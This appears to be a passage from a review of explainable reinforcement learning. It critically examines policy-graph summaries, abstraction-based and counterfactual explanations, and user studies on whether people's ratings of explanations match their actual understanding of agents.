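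A model fitted to data can't be expected to agree exactly, so later researchers have relaxed that requirement. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) permits approximate summaries and measures their average error. In the MicroRTS example, the rule D = 3N predicts 9 points of damage for three soldiers, which is off by 3 whether they are all Light or all Heavy. That error might be acceptable to a spectator but not to someone choosing which soldier to build. Neither Madumal and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such an error for their graphs.

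### Summarising a whole policy with CAPS

CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries), introduced by McCalmon and colleagues in 2022, maps an agent's whole strategy and lets the user choose how coarse the map should be. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extended CAPS and tested it on people.

The program records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and groups similar states into clusters. Each cluster becomes a node, and arrows show which actions the agent takes there and where they lead. A person supplies simple descriptions, such as "on the left slope" and "moving right slowly", and the program labels each node with the descriptions that fit most of its states. The graph summarises behaviour and is not a structural causal model, because its arrows show only what usually follows what.

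The clusters form a tree, so cutting the tree higher up gives fewer and broader nodes. By default CAPS picks the cut that minimises

value error + average entropy + λ × number of nodes.

The value error measures how badly the graph's transitions reproduce the agent's own estimates of future reward. Entropy measures how mixed the agent's actions are within a node, and is zero if the agent always takes the same action there. Both tend to fall as the graph grows, so the last term adds a penalty, λ, for each additional node. Someone still has to choose λ, and the formula doesn't account for what a particular reader can follow.

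For their first study, Liu and colleagues recruited 163 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each one frame of MountainCar. Most people also saw a graph from CAPS or one of two older methods. They had to find the node that matched the frame and then choose the agent's next action.

| Graph | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
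| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives the last comparison as 80 per cent against 10, which does not match its table. The advantage is large on either set of figures, but abstraction may explain little of it. Only the CAPS graph had labels in plain English, although the one from Zahavy and colleagues had pictures. Only one person in 39 could find the right node in the Topin and Veloso graph, which suggests that people couldn't tell what its nodes meant. A fair comparison would put the same kind of labels on all three graphs.

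The test was also close to reading a diagram, because the researchers told people the correct node before they chose an action, and the arrows leaving that node name the agent's actions. Accuracy without a graph was 3 per cent, far below the third expected from guessing among three actions, so people evidently had a wrong idea of the task. Most newcomers would probably drive straight at the hill on the right, but the car has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. CAPS usefully gave people the correct answer in a readable form, but the study did not check whether they could apply it without the graph.

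Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the CAPS graph. They report that the size chosen by the formula offered the best balance between comprehension and low entropy. Finding the right node was the main difficulty at every size, and people who found it chose the right action about 90 per cent of the time. This suggests that a node's description should be easy to match to what people see on the screen, however many nodes the graph has.

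The second study let students ask up to three "what if" questions about an agent. The program answered with the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. In a simple grid world, confidence in understanding the agent rose for 15 of 51 students and fell for 10. Another limit on the grid-world result is that 31 students started with the highest confidence rating, so theirs could not rise. In MountainCar, confidence rose for 21 of 44 students and fell for 8. (The abstract's figure of 68.2 per cent would be 30 of 44.) The study had no comparison group and used one level of abstraction for each task, so it doesn't help to decide between levels.

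### Leaving facts out of the explanation

Research on planners provides better evidence that less detail can help. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, asked 28 students to play a version of Sokoban without knowing exactly what each action required. After every invalid move, half of them saw a full description of the rules and the current state, while the other half saw only the parts related to the failed requirement. The second group finished faster on average (163.5 seconds against 200.9) and reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1 on a 20-point scale), with the largest difference in mental demand. The paper gives no significance tests, and with 14 people per group the results are only suggestive.

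In 2025, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati reported a larger experiment in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*. Their program can combine four ways of simplifying a planner's model: dropping facts, ignoring chance, replacing the final goal with a nearer one, and removing actions irrelevant to the question. They assigned 180 people to six versions of an explanation of a travel plan, 30 to each. One version used all four simplifications, four versions each omitted one, and the last presented the full model. Participants then had to work out how the traveller could speed up the journey.

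| Version | Length in characters | Correct answers (of 30) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 22 | 238 s |
| Chance left in | 1,805 | 23 | 281 s |
| Irrelevant actions left in | 2,274 | 24 | 370 s |
| Final goal kept | 2,429 | 17 | 249 s |
| All facts left in | 3,211 | 20 | 300 s |
| Full model | 4,596 | 18 | 394 s |

The times include only people who answered correctly. People were much faster with the fully simplified version than with the full model (p = 0.0004), and faster than with the version that included irrelevant actions (p = 0.002). The advantage over the version with all the facts is less certain, because p = 0.029 would not be significant after a standard correction for five comparisons.

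Sreedharan and colleagues also report a drastic fall in correct answers with the full model, from 22 of 30 people to 18 of 30, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Among those who finished in time and passed an attention check, the full-model group did slightly better, with 18 of 21 correct compared with 22 of 27. The study therefore establishes a benefit in speed but not in accuracy.

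People were faster partly because they had less to read. The full model was about 3,100 characters longer, or around 500 words, which takes most people about two minutes to read. The gap in average times was just over two and a half minutes. But length can't be the whole explanation, because people took longer with irrelevant actions than with all the facts left in, even though the text with irrelevant actions was over 900 characters shorter. An action that might matter but doesn't seems to take more thought than an extra fact.

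More detailed explanations can still get higher ratings. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people rated a robot's richer explanations as more complete than its basic ones (p = 0.046 after correction), but this doesn't show whether they understood the robot better.

### Matching the detail to the listener

A beginner and an expert may need different explanations of the same action. The 2021 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues proposes a way for a program to choose the level of abstraction when it doesn't know how much the listener knows. The program infers the listener's knowledge from the alternative the listener suggests.

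Their example is a rover on Mars that returns to its base before collecting a rock sample, because sampling requires a battery level above 75 per cent. A newcomer might ask why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock. An engineer might suggest driving there and charging from the solar cells on the way. This suggestion shows that the engineer already knows about the battery and only needs to hear why solar charging won't work.

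The program finds its answer in three steps:

1. It builds simplified versions of the planner's model by dropping different combinations of facts, such as the battery level.
2. It rules out every version in which the listener's plan would fail, since someone who saw the task that way would not have suggested the plan.
3. It searches for the cheapest set of facts that would make the plan fail in all the remaining versions, and explains those.

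Dropping a fact removes requirements from actions and never adds any, so a plan that fails in the simplified model must also fail in the full one. The listener can therefore trust a simple explanation of why a plan won't work without seeing the rest of the model. However, a plan that looks fine in the simplified model may still fail for a reason that model omits. In one rover problem, the program could refute the listener's plan with 2 changes to their understanding of the task, whereas explaining everything would have taken 55.

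The method needs a list of what each action requires, and an action influence model doesn't include one. If a StarCraft II user suggested something impossible, such as training marines without barracks, a program with this list could also infer what the user doesn't know and explain only the missing requirement.

Nobody has yet shown that matching explanations to users' expertise works better than giving everyone the simple version. In the Sokoban study, the program chose at random which failed requirement to explain, rather than estimating what the player knew, and the study did not compare players with different levels of expertise. The 120-person study had mostly inexperienced players and did not adapt its explanations to them. A direct test would randomly assign both beginners and experienced players to an abstract or a detailed explanation. If matching matters, the explanation that works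 better should depend on the player's experience, or at least the size of the difference should.

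## Other counterfactual explanations and how users did with them

However much detail an explanation contains, it can still answer a different question from the one the listener had in mind. Someone who asks why an agent didn't act differently may want to know any of three things:

- what would have followed from the other action
- what would have had to be different for the agent to choose it
- what in the agent's training made it prefer the action it took.

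*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that must get around a wall to reach its goal. The upper route looks shorter but passes close to some stairs, and the robot takes the lower route. Suppose it fell down the stairs a few times early in training, when it still moved almost at random, and has avoided them since.

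| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would have followed from going up? | The robot would have walked past the stairs and reached the goal sooner. |
| What would have made it go up? | It would have gone up if there had been no stairs on that side. |
| What in training made it prefer going down? | Falling down the stairs lowered its value estimates for the squares near them. |

The first answer makes the robot's choice look like a mistake, and only the third explains how the robot came to make it. The second and third answers can also differ. If somebody puts a gate across the stairs and the robot's sensors can't detect gates, the robot will make the same choice, and the falls will still be the reason for it. Alabdulkarim and colleagues suggest that a user who learns about the stairs could block them, but their method doesn't check whether this would change the robot's route.

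Action influence models are meant to answer the first question, and the surrogate tree in the distal explanation model answers the second. Other researchers have built and tested quite different methods for all three questions.

### Showing where the other action would have led

One way to answer the first question is to make the agent take the other action in a simulator and watch what happens. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts six works that compare an agent's course with one in which at least one action differs. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show people both courses in the same video. They tested their method, COViz, on agents that drive a car on a simulated motorway and can speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. At every moment of a drive, the program does the following:

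1. It notes the action the agent prefers and the one it ranks second.
2. It forces the second-ranked action, then lets the agent follow its own policy for a few more steps.
3. It resets the simulator to the original state and continues with the preferred action.

In the video, a red rectangle starts on top of the agent's car and moves away from it as the two courses diverge.

The program simulates 200 drives, which produce far more pairs of courses than anyone could watch. It picks four pairs by the difference in value between their end points:

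importance = |V(end of chosen course) − V(end of other course)|,

where V is the agent's own estimate of the return from a state. If the two courses end in states worth 9.0 and 6.5, the importance is 2.5. Amitai and colleagues also tried picking moments when the agent's Q-values for its actions differed most. In those states the car steered straight back after the forced move, so the two courses looked almost the same. They suggest forcing several actions in a row instead.

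The user studies used three agents trained with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. One agent, for example, earned 8 points for keeping right, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk watched four scenes per agent and then judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized. The main baseline was reward decomposition, a bar chart that splits the agent's expected return by type of reward. Some participants saw both the chart and the outcomes, and a control group saw only clips of the agent driving.

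| Explanation | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | – |
| Outcomes (COViz) | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, users did significantly better with the combination than with either part alone, and the two parts did not differ significantly. Everyone in the second study saw all three kinds of explanation, with the combination always last, so practice may have contributed to its advantage. In the first study, each person saw only one kind, and the advantage was about the same size.

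The scores for the single explanations are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues describe them as better than random, but guessing between two rewards would be right half the time. The description can be correct only if the questions had a third option, such as "both equally", which would lower chance to about a third. In that case, people who saw only the clips would have done no better than guessing, and the outcomes alone would have added roughly ten percentage points.

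Showing outcomes may not be enough, because different motives can produce the same one. A car that moves into the right-hand lane may be earning its reward for changing lanes or for keeping right. The bars show which reward the agent expects, and the video shows how it acts to get it. Combining them takes more work, however, because the developer has to train the agent with a separate output for each reward.

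### Finding a state in which the agent would have acted differently

Research on the second question borrowed methods for explaining programs that classify images or table rows. If a program rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation might be that it would have accepted the same applicant with a higher income. These methods usually look for the smallest change to the input that changes the output.

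*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) applies this idea to the game Space Invaders by generating altered screens on which the agent would act differently. In its user study, people with no expertise in machine learning had to say which of two agents was flawed. The flawed agent couldn't see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen, which people could work out if the altered screens changed other objects but not the cannon.

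*GANterfactual-RL* trains a network to turn screens where the agent takes one action into similar screens where it takes another. When the researchers tested the altered screens on five agents, only 46 to 70 per cent produced the intended action, depending on the agent.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) argue in *RACCER* that searching for the nearest state is the wrong approach. Two states can look almost the same yet be many actions apart, or one may be unreachable from the other. Chance events along the way may also change the situation so that the agent no longer takes the expected action. Counting changed features can also rule out a state only one action away because irrelevant features have changed.

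People may not want the nearest change as an explanation of a classifier's decision either. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, whose preferred explanation matched the nearest one in only 64 per cent of cases.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested their alternative, also called RACCER, in a game on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent has to shoot a dragon, which it can do only from the same row or column with nothing in between. Trees and walls may block the middle column. The agent can chop them down or walk round them, but they sometimes come back.

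RACCER looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the agent takes the wanted action. It gives each sequence three scores, and lower is better for all of them:

R = the number of actions in the sequence

F = 1 − the probability that the agent would take all these actions

S = 1 − the probability that the agent takes the wanted action at the end.

The total is a weighted sum of the three, with R scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here are two invented candidates, with equal weights and R divided by a maximum of 20 actions:

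| | Actions | R | Probability of the sequence | F | Wanted action follows | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 2 | 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.60 | 9 times in 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Second state | 6 | 0.30 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 | 0.47 | 5 times in 10 | 0.50 | 1.27 |

RACCER would show the user the first state. It finds candidates by growing a tree of possible futures, extending a promising or little-explored branch in each of 300 rounds. It runs each action sequence ten times to estimate S. After the last round, it discards states in which the agent would not take the desired action.

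This changes the question slightly. Someone who asks why the agent didn't shoot learns when it will shoot, for instance once it has moved two squares to the left. That is useful to a person who controls the actions, such as a loan applicant who can try to earn more. It is less useful in the stairs example, because nothing the robot does will remove the stairs. A nearest-state method could remove them from the state, but RACCER could find only a later point on the route where the robot turns upwards.

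In the dragon game, all the states RACCER found obeyed the rules and led to the requested action. Of the states from a version of GANterfactual-RL, 76 per cent obeyed the rules and 58 per cent led to the requested action. But RACCER found a state for only 75 per cent of requests. About two-thirds of its failures were on requests for an action a well-trained agent would never take, such as moving left when the dragon is on the far right.

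Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the 121 who passed the attention checks. Of these, 63 saw explanations from RACCER and 58 from GANterfactual-RL. Participants studied two agents in turn, one that avoided costly moves and one that finished as quickly as it could. For each agent, they saw ten states with the action it took, along with two counterfactual states in which it would have chopped or shot. They then predicted its action in ten new states without explanations.

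People who had seen RACCER's explanations got 76.2 per cent of their predictions right, and those who had seen the baseline's got 70.9 per cent (p = 0.019 in a one-tailed test). That is about one more correct prediction in 20. No group went without explanations, so we can't tell from the study whether either method is better than just watching the agent. RACCER's advantage may also have little to do with how easily the agent can reach the states RACCER picks. Many of the baseline's states were incorrect, and if participants saw some of them, they learned false things about the agent. A fairer baseline would look for the nearest state that leads to the wanted action.

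RACCER is also slow. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) applied it to a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations and 38 state variables, where each explanation took 191 seconds on average. A variant with a different search algorithm took 35 seconds. Another variant, which took 71 seconds, changes the agent's past actions instead of its future ones, so it suits questions asked in hindsight. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond after more than half a day of training, but 18 per cent of the states it generated were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. Gajcin and colleagues have not yet tested these explanations on users.

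If a user can change the agent's surroundings, the most helpful explanation may show a state the agent could not have reached by itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* takes this approach with agents that learned to make coffee in a fixed simulated world. Before the test, the researchers moved, blocked or removed an object. A network that predicts backwards in time then generated a picture of the state in which the agent would have acted correctly. When an essential object had moved, 86 per cent of people who saw these pictures identified the problem, compared with 33 per cent of people who did not. When a non-essential object was missing, 27 per cent and 3 per cent did so. However, these agents were model-based, and the researchers deliberately trained them so narrowly that small changes would make them fail.

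### Recording what the agent learned from

Ordinary training merges all sources of reward into one value, so nobody can tell afterwards how much of it came from the stairs. Alabdulkarim and colleagues therefore train an extra model for each source of reward alongside the agent. These influence predictors learn from the agent's experience but don't affect its behaviour. For a source c, the predictor learns

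U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward from that source alone and s′ is the next state. The equation resembles the one for Q-values, except that the absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number. Suppose a fall costs 1 point and γ is 0.5. The influence of the stairs is then 1 for a step onto them, 0.5 for a step that leaves one more to go, and 0.25 for the step before that.

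When a user suggests a different action, the program simulates both courses of action and averages each predictor's values along each one. If the stairs have more influence on the route up, the program answers that the robot fears falling down them and that "going down feels safer". This answer is based only on a higher average on one of the two routes, although its wording suggests an emotion.

That average can also mislead. Because of the maximum in the equation, the predictor estimates how soon the robot could reach the stairs if it tried to, not how likely it is to fall down them. A robot that always walks past the stairs safely would get nearly the same explanation as one that often slips.

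Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked the predictors by using them to predict the agent's actions in a simple maze. Subtracting the negative influence from the positive one correctly predicted the agent's action 72 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent when at least one influence was above 0.1. As with a surrogate policy, this agreement doesn't establish that the predictors give the agent's real reasons.

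In their user study, 81 participants, again from Prolific, predicted whether an agent would go up or down in a maze with a goal and some coloured shapes. In the first maze, the program chose which shapes were dangerous only after the participant had answered, so every answer was wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, with one of three explanations or none, and made predictions for two more mazes with the same dangerous shapes. The group sizes in the table follow from the percentages.

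| Explanation | People | Second maze correct | Third maze correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 21 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 21 | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 19 | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| None | 20 | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Users did significantly better with experiential explanations than with none, but not significantly better than with the other two kinds. For both mazes together, 18 of 21 people succeeded with experiential explanations and 11 of 20 succeeded with none, a difference with a p-value of about 0.04 on an exact test. This result is fragile, because one more mistake in the experiential group would have raised the p-value above 0.05.

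The experiential group also had an advantage because they learned from their explanations which shapes were dangerous, the one fact they needed for the next two mazes. The Q-value group learned only that one route was worth, say, 9.84 and the other 9.66. A plain note naming the dangerous shapes might have worked just as well, without any influence predictors.

Participants' written reasons, which Alabdulkarim and colleagues analysed, provide evidence that people used the explanations. In the experiential group, 71 per cent cited the kinds of things their explanations contained, namely dangerous objects and rewards, compared with 28 per cent in the Q-value group and 21 per cent in the map group. Many people in the latter two groups relied on what they had seen the agent do before.

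### What the methods need, and whether they are causal

| Method | Simulator | Access to training | Named sources of reward | Information from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COViz | Yes, with a way to reset it | No | No | A ranking of its actions |
| RACCER | Yes | No | No | Q-values or action probabilities |
| Experiential Explanations | Yes, or a learned world model | Yes | Yes | Its experience during training |

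Access to training is the most restrictive of these requirements because it rules out any trained agent whose training records no longer exist. A simulator is easy to provide for a game but much harder to provide for a household robot.

None of the three methods contains a structural causal model, though COViz comes closest. It intervenes on the agent's action, and the simulator generates what follows. If resetting the simulator also restores the random numbers behind the other cars' movements, both trajectories face the same random events, as in Pearl's three-step method. Either way, the user sees what followed from each action but not which variables mediated the effect, so COViz has no equivalent of a causal chain.

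RACCER is contrastive but doesn't identify a cause, because the state it finds may differ from the original in several ways. If the agent has moved two squares and a tree has grown back, for example, the user can't tell which change mattered. Halpern and Pearl's minimality condition would also require testing smaller sets of changes. The problem may be mild in the dragon game, where RACCER's states differed from the original in only 11 per cent of features on average.

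Experiential Explanations sound the most causal but are the least causal, because their influence predictors come from a single training run. The predictors show where a source of reward was close, but not what the agent would have learned without it. To show that the penalty for falling caused the robot to avoid the stairs, one would have to train it again without the penalty and see whether it still avoided them. Nashed and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they changed the reward for repairs.

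### When contrasts help

Contrastive explanations are meant to be easier to understand because they leave out what the listener already knows. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this with decision trees that described an agent's whole policy in a maze. A complete tree gave the agent's action at every leaf, while a contrastive tree gave it only where the agent differed from a player called Alice and labelled the other leaves "same as Alice". Participants had memorised Alice's rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if something was in the way.

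Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten. Each participant used four trees of each kind to predict the agent's action. The researchers excluded 36 of the original 87 people for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are comfortable reading such trees.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct: complete | Correct: contrastive |
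|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, and the contrastive tree never did significantly better on any measure, even when it was half the size of the complete one. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the effort of keeping Alice's rule in mind may explain this. That effort might be smaller outside the experiment, since people who ask "why not?" usually have their own alternative in mind and don't have to memorise someone else's. The study also tested descriptions of a whole policy, so it provides little evidence about contrastive answers for a single action.

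A better understanding of an agent doesn't always lead to better decisions about it. At the end of the RACCER study, people chose which of the two agents to use to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. They chose correctly 53 per cent of the time after seeing RACCER's explanations and 59 per cent after seeing GANterfactual-RL's, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

*GANterfactual-RL* had already found something similar with three Pacman agents. Its explanations helped people recognise each agent's goal, but did not help them choose which agent should play for points and which for survival. The paper's explanation is that the choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, although an aggressive one can earn a lot by eating blue ghosts.

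In *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gajcin also tested semifactuals, which describe a change that would have made no difference. In a farming example, more rain would not have made the fruit heavier. Her semifactuals had no significant effect on people's understanding of the agent compared with a baseline method.

Which explanation people prefer may depend on what they want to do with it. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed six confusing scenes in a smart home or office to 17 people recruited through personal contacts. The system follows written rules rather than a learned policy. In one scene, the blinds are only halfway down. The causal explanation is that someone pressed the button twice and the plant lights are off. The counterfactual explanation is that the blinds would have gone all the way down if the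 plant lights had been on.

Participants had no strong overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. They tended to prefer causal ones under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation, especially if the explanation included an action they could take. They rated the language of the causal explanations higher (4.24 against 2.94) and the content about equally (3.53 for causal and 3.65 for counterfactual).

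The study had only 17 participants and didn't test their understanding, so it shows only what this group liked. Trapp and colleagues also reminded participants before each scene that all the explanations were correct. That is easy to guarantee when the rules are written down, but nobody can guarantee it for a learned agent, and a user who acts on an incorrect counterfactual will change the wrong thing.

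## Whether users' ratings match their understanding

Studies of explanations often ask people how well they understood an agent and treat a high rating as evidence that the explanation worked. Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often call an explanation successful on the strength of ratings, without testing it on its intended users or for its intended purpose. Going from "users rated this explanation highly" to "it improved their understanding" requires several assumptions:

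- People can tell how well they understand the agent.
- Their ratings reflect that understanding, and not how simple or familiar the explanation seems.
- An explanation with a higher average rating has therefore taught people more than one with a lower average.

The 120-person study already gives some reason for doubt, because causal explanations improved people's predictions without significantly raising their ratings of their own understanding.

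### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared ratings and understanding directly. They asked 100 people to work out what an agent was trying to achieve in Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents with different rewards:

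- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill or blue ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for each time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

They included the last goal to see whether people would recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

Each question showed one moment from a game and an explanation of the agent's decision, and participants chose one of the four goals, so guessing would give an accuracy of 25 per cent. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which produced 400 answers per kind. Afterwards they rated their confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

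| Explanation | What people saw | Correct goal | Confidence (of 5) | Ease (of 5) | Understanding (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | What the agent did from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward summary | A chart and description of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
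| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influence the next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Towers and colleagues' study shows how far researchers can trust users' ratings as a measure of understanding. They did not test any explanation based on a causal model, so the study provides no evidence about how good action influence models are.

Only the similar videos beat chance for every goal, with accuracy ranging from about 40 per cent for eating dots to 69 per cent for eating energy pills and ghosts. The reward summary also beat chance overall, but mainly because people identified the "lose a life" agent half the time. That agent is the only one that expects negative rewards, so it can be recognised by the minus sign. Accuracy for the other three goals was about 30 per cent.

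People given the next-action sentences identified the "survive" agent 46.5 per cent of the time. However, they would often have been right about that agent even if the sentences had not helped, because they chose "survive" in 144 of the 400 answers, or 36 per cent.

The test favours explanations that show the future, since a goal concerns what an agent does over a long period. The video and the reward summary both show the future, and Towers (2025) presents both as his own methods in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*. This is a reason to be cautious about which explanation did best, but it matters less when comparing ratings with accuracy.

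### Confidence without understanding

People were often confident when they had learned almost nothing. With the saliency maps, they said they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and 24 per cent of those were correct. With the next-action sentences, they were confident in 220 answers and got 28 per cent of them right.

The ratings also put the explanations in the wrong order. The video came first on every rating, as it did on accuracy, but the reward summary came last on every rating despite being the second most accurate. A researcher with only the ratings would have preferred the next-action sentences, which barely beat guessing. Towers and colleagues suggest that people disliked the reward summary because it was the most technical explanation and required some knowledge of how agents learn from rewards. If so, the ratings partly measured how hard the explanation was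 to read. (Without the reward summary, the ratings would have put the other three in the right order, so this evidence depends heavily on one explanation.)

Towers and colleagues also report that people's ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. This is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems. If everyone had guessed, about 32 people in 100 would have got all four questions wrong, and the actual numbers were 33 for the saliency maps and 28 for the next-action sentences. Differences between people's scores on these two explanations were therefore mostly luck, which ratings could not be expected to predict.

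The video was informative, and with it people's confidence was a better guide to whether their answers were right. Accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones, leaving aside the five "very unconfident" answers, of which four were right. So people may have some sense of how much they have understood when an explanation is informative, but fail to notice when it isn't. The clearest sign of this is that participants who saw the saliency maps rated their understanding 3.23 on average, though they did no better than chance.

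Some low scores may reflect haste. The correlation between the total time people took and their accuracy was 0.325. Towers and colleagues call this weak and say that slower participants were not significantly more accurate, but with 100 people, a correlation of that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The survey checked at the start that people understood the task but had no attention checks later, and several participants said they were confused. Careless answers would weaken any link between ratings and accuracy.

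### Empty explanations

If ratings measured what an explanation taught, people should give uninformative explanations low ratings. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When participants made a mistake during practice, a program recommended the best move. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

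The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the program, or in how much they thought the explanations explained. But people who had seen useful explanations scored 0.129 on the test puzzles, compared with 0.102 for those who had seen empty ones (p = 0.024). The score combines speed and accuracy, so someone who solved a puzzle in the minimum two moves would score 0.129 after 30 seconds and 0.102 after 48.

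With only about 30 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference in ratings does not show that people liked the explanations equally. The researchers also discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes. Useful explanations were not significantly better than none. The abstract says the study shows that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality, but the empty explanations did not significantly raise satisfaction either. The study does show that a survey could miss a difference that appeared in people's play. The participants were learning chess from explanations written by people, so the result applies only indirectly to explanations of an agent.

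Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked whether people know how well they can predict a system, which is closer to task prediction. They showed 200 people how a program classified 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its output for new sentences. Some participants also saw how much each word mattered, either as coloured highlighting or as a bar chart. Afterwards, everyone rated six statements about how predictable the program was.

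The correlation between these ratings and how accurately people predicted the program was 0.05. With 200 people, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.19, so a researcher could learn very little from the ratings about who could predict the program. Highlighting made the program feel more predictable than bar charts did, although both contained the same information. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. When the researchers made the program partly random, people predicted it much less accurately but did not rate it as less predictable.

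In a statistical model that also accounted for trust and several other factors, however, people who found the program more predictable did predict it somewhat better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on their own judgement of whether a review was positive, which gave them an illusion of understanding the program. StarCraft II players might similarly mistake their knowledge of the game for knowledge of the agent.

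### Testing what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers argue that an explanation should be actionable, meaning that it changes what people do, and that researchers should measure this by observing behaviour. They add that ratings can depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded, which makes results hard to reproduce. They propose the following measures for people who are debugging an agent or working alongside one:

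| Measure | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts what the agent will do next | May be easy to guess and reveals little about long-term aims |
| Goal | Chooses the agent's overall goal from a list | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Identifies what the agent is trying to do over the next few actions | Has no agreed definition |
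| Counterfactual change | Identifies a change that would make the agent act differently | Many counterfactual explanations already contain the answer |
| Time | Answers a question or completes a task, with the time recorded | Varies a lot for unrelated reasons |
| Team performance | Completes a task together with the agent | A team can do well without explanations |

For teams, they also suggest counting how often people and agents get in each other's way, though this is difficult to measure.

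Both StarCraft II studies used next-action prediction as their main test, and the goal study provides evidence for one of the doubts they raise about it. Participants who read sentences naming the agent's next action could identify its goal only 28.7 per cent of the time, although anyone who read such a sentence would get full marks for predicting that action. In StarCraft II, a person might correctly predict a supply depot because the agent has only one, without realising that the depot is for a larger army. Another person might understand that the agent is preparing to attack but score lower because they don't know whether depots or barracks come next.

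Participants can also answer correctly by guessing. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group without explanations, to show how well people can do by guessing. They also suggest asking people to predict several actions in a row, or to name the action the agent ranks lowest. Neither change would fully rule out guessing, but a longer sequence would be harder to guess and would reveal more about the agent's strategy.

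Replacing the test with goal identification would not work well for action influence models. Their explanations always end with the reward variables, so people could read the goal off the explanation. If the person who drew the graph had misunderstood the agent's reward, everyone would read off the same wrong goal. Distal explanations have a similar problem with sub-goals, because they name a later action. A counterfactual test would suit both methods better, as long as it used changes the explanations had not mentioned. For example, researchers could show participants a state with one more barracks, ask whether the agent would still build a depot, and then run the agent to check.

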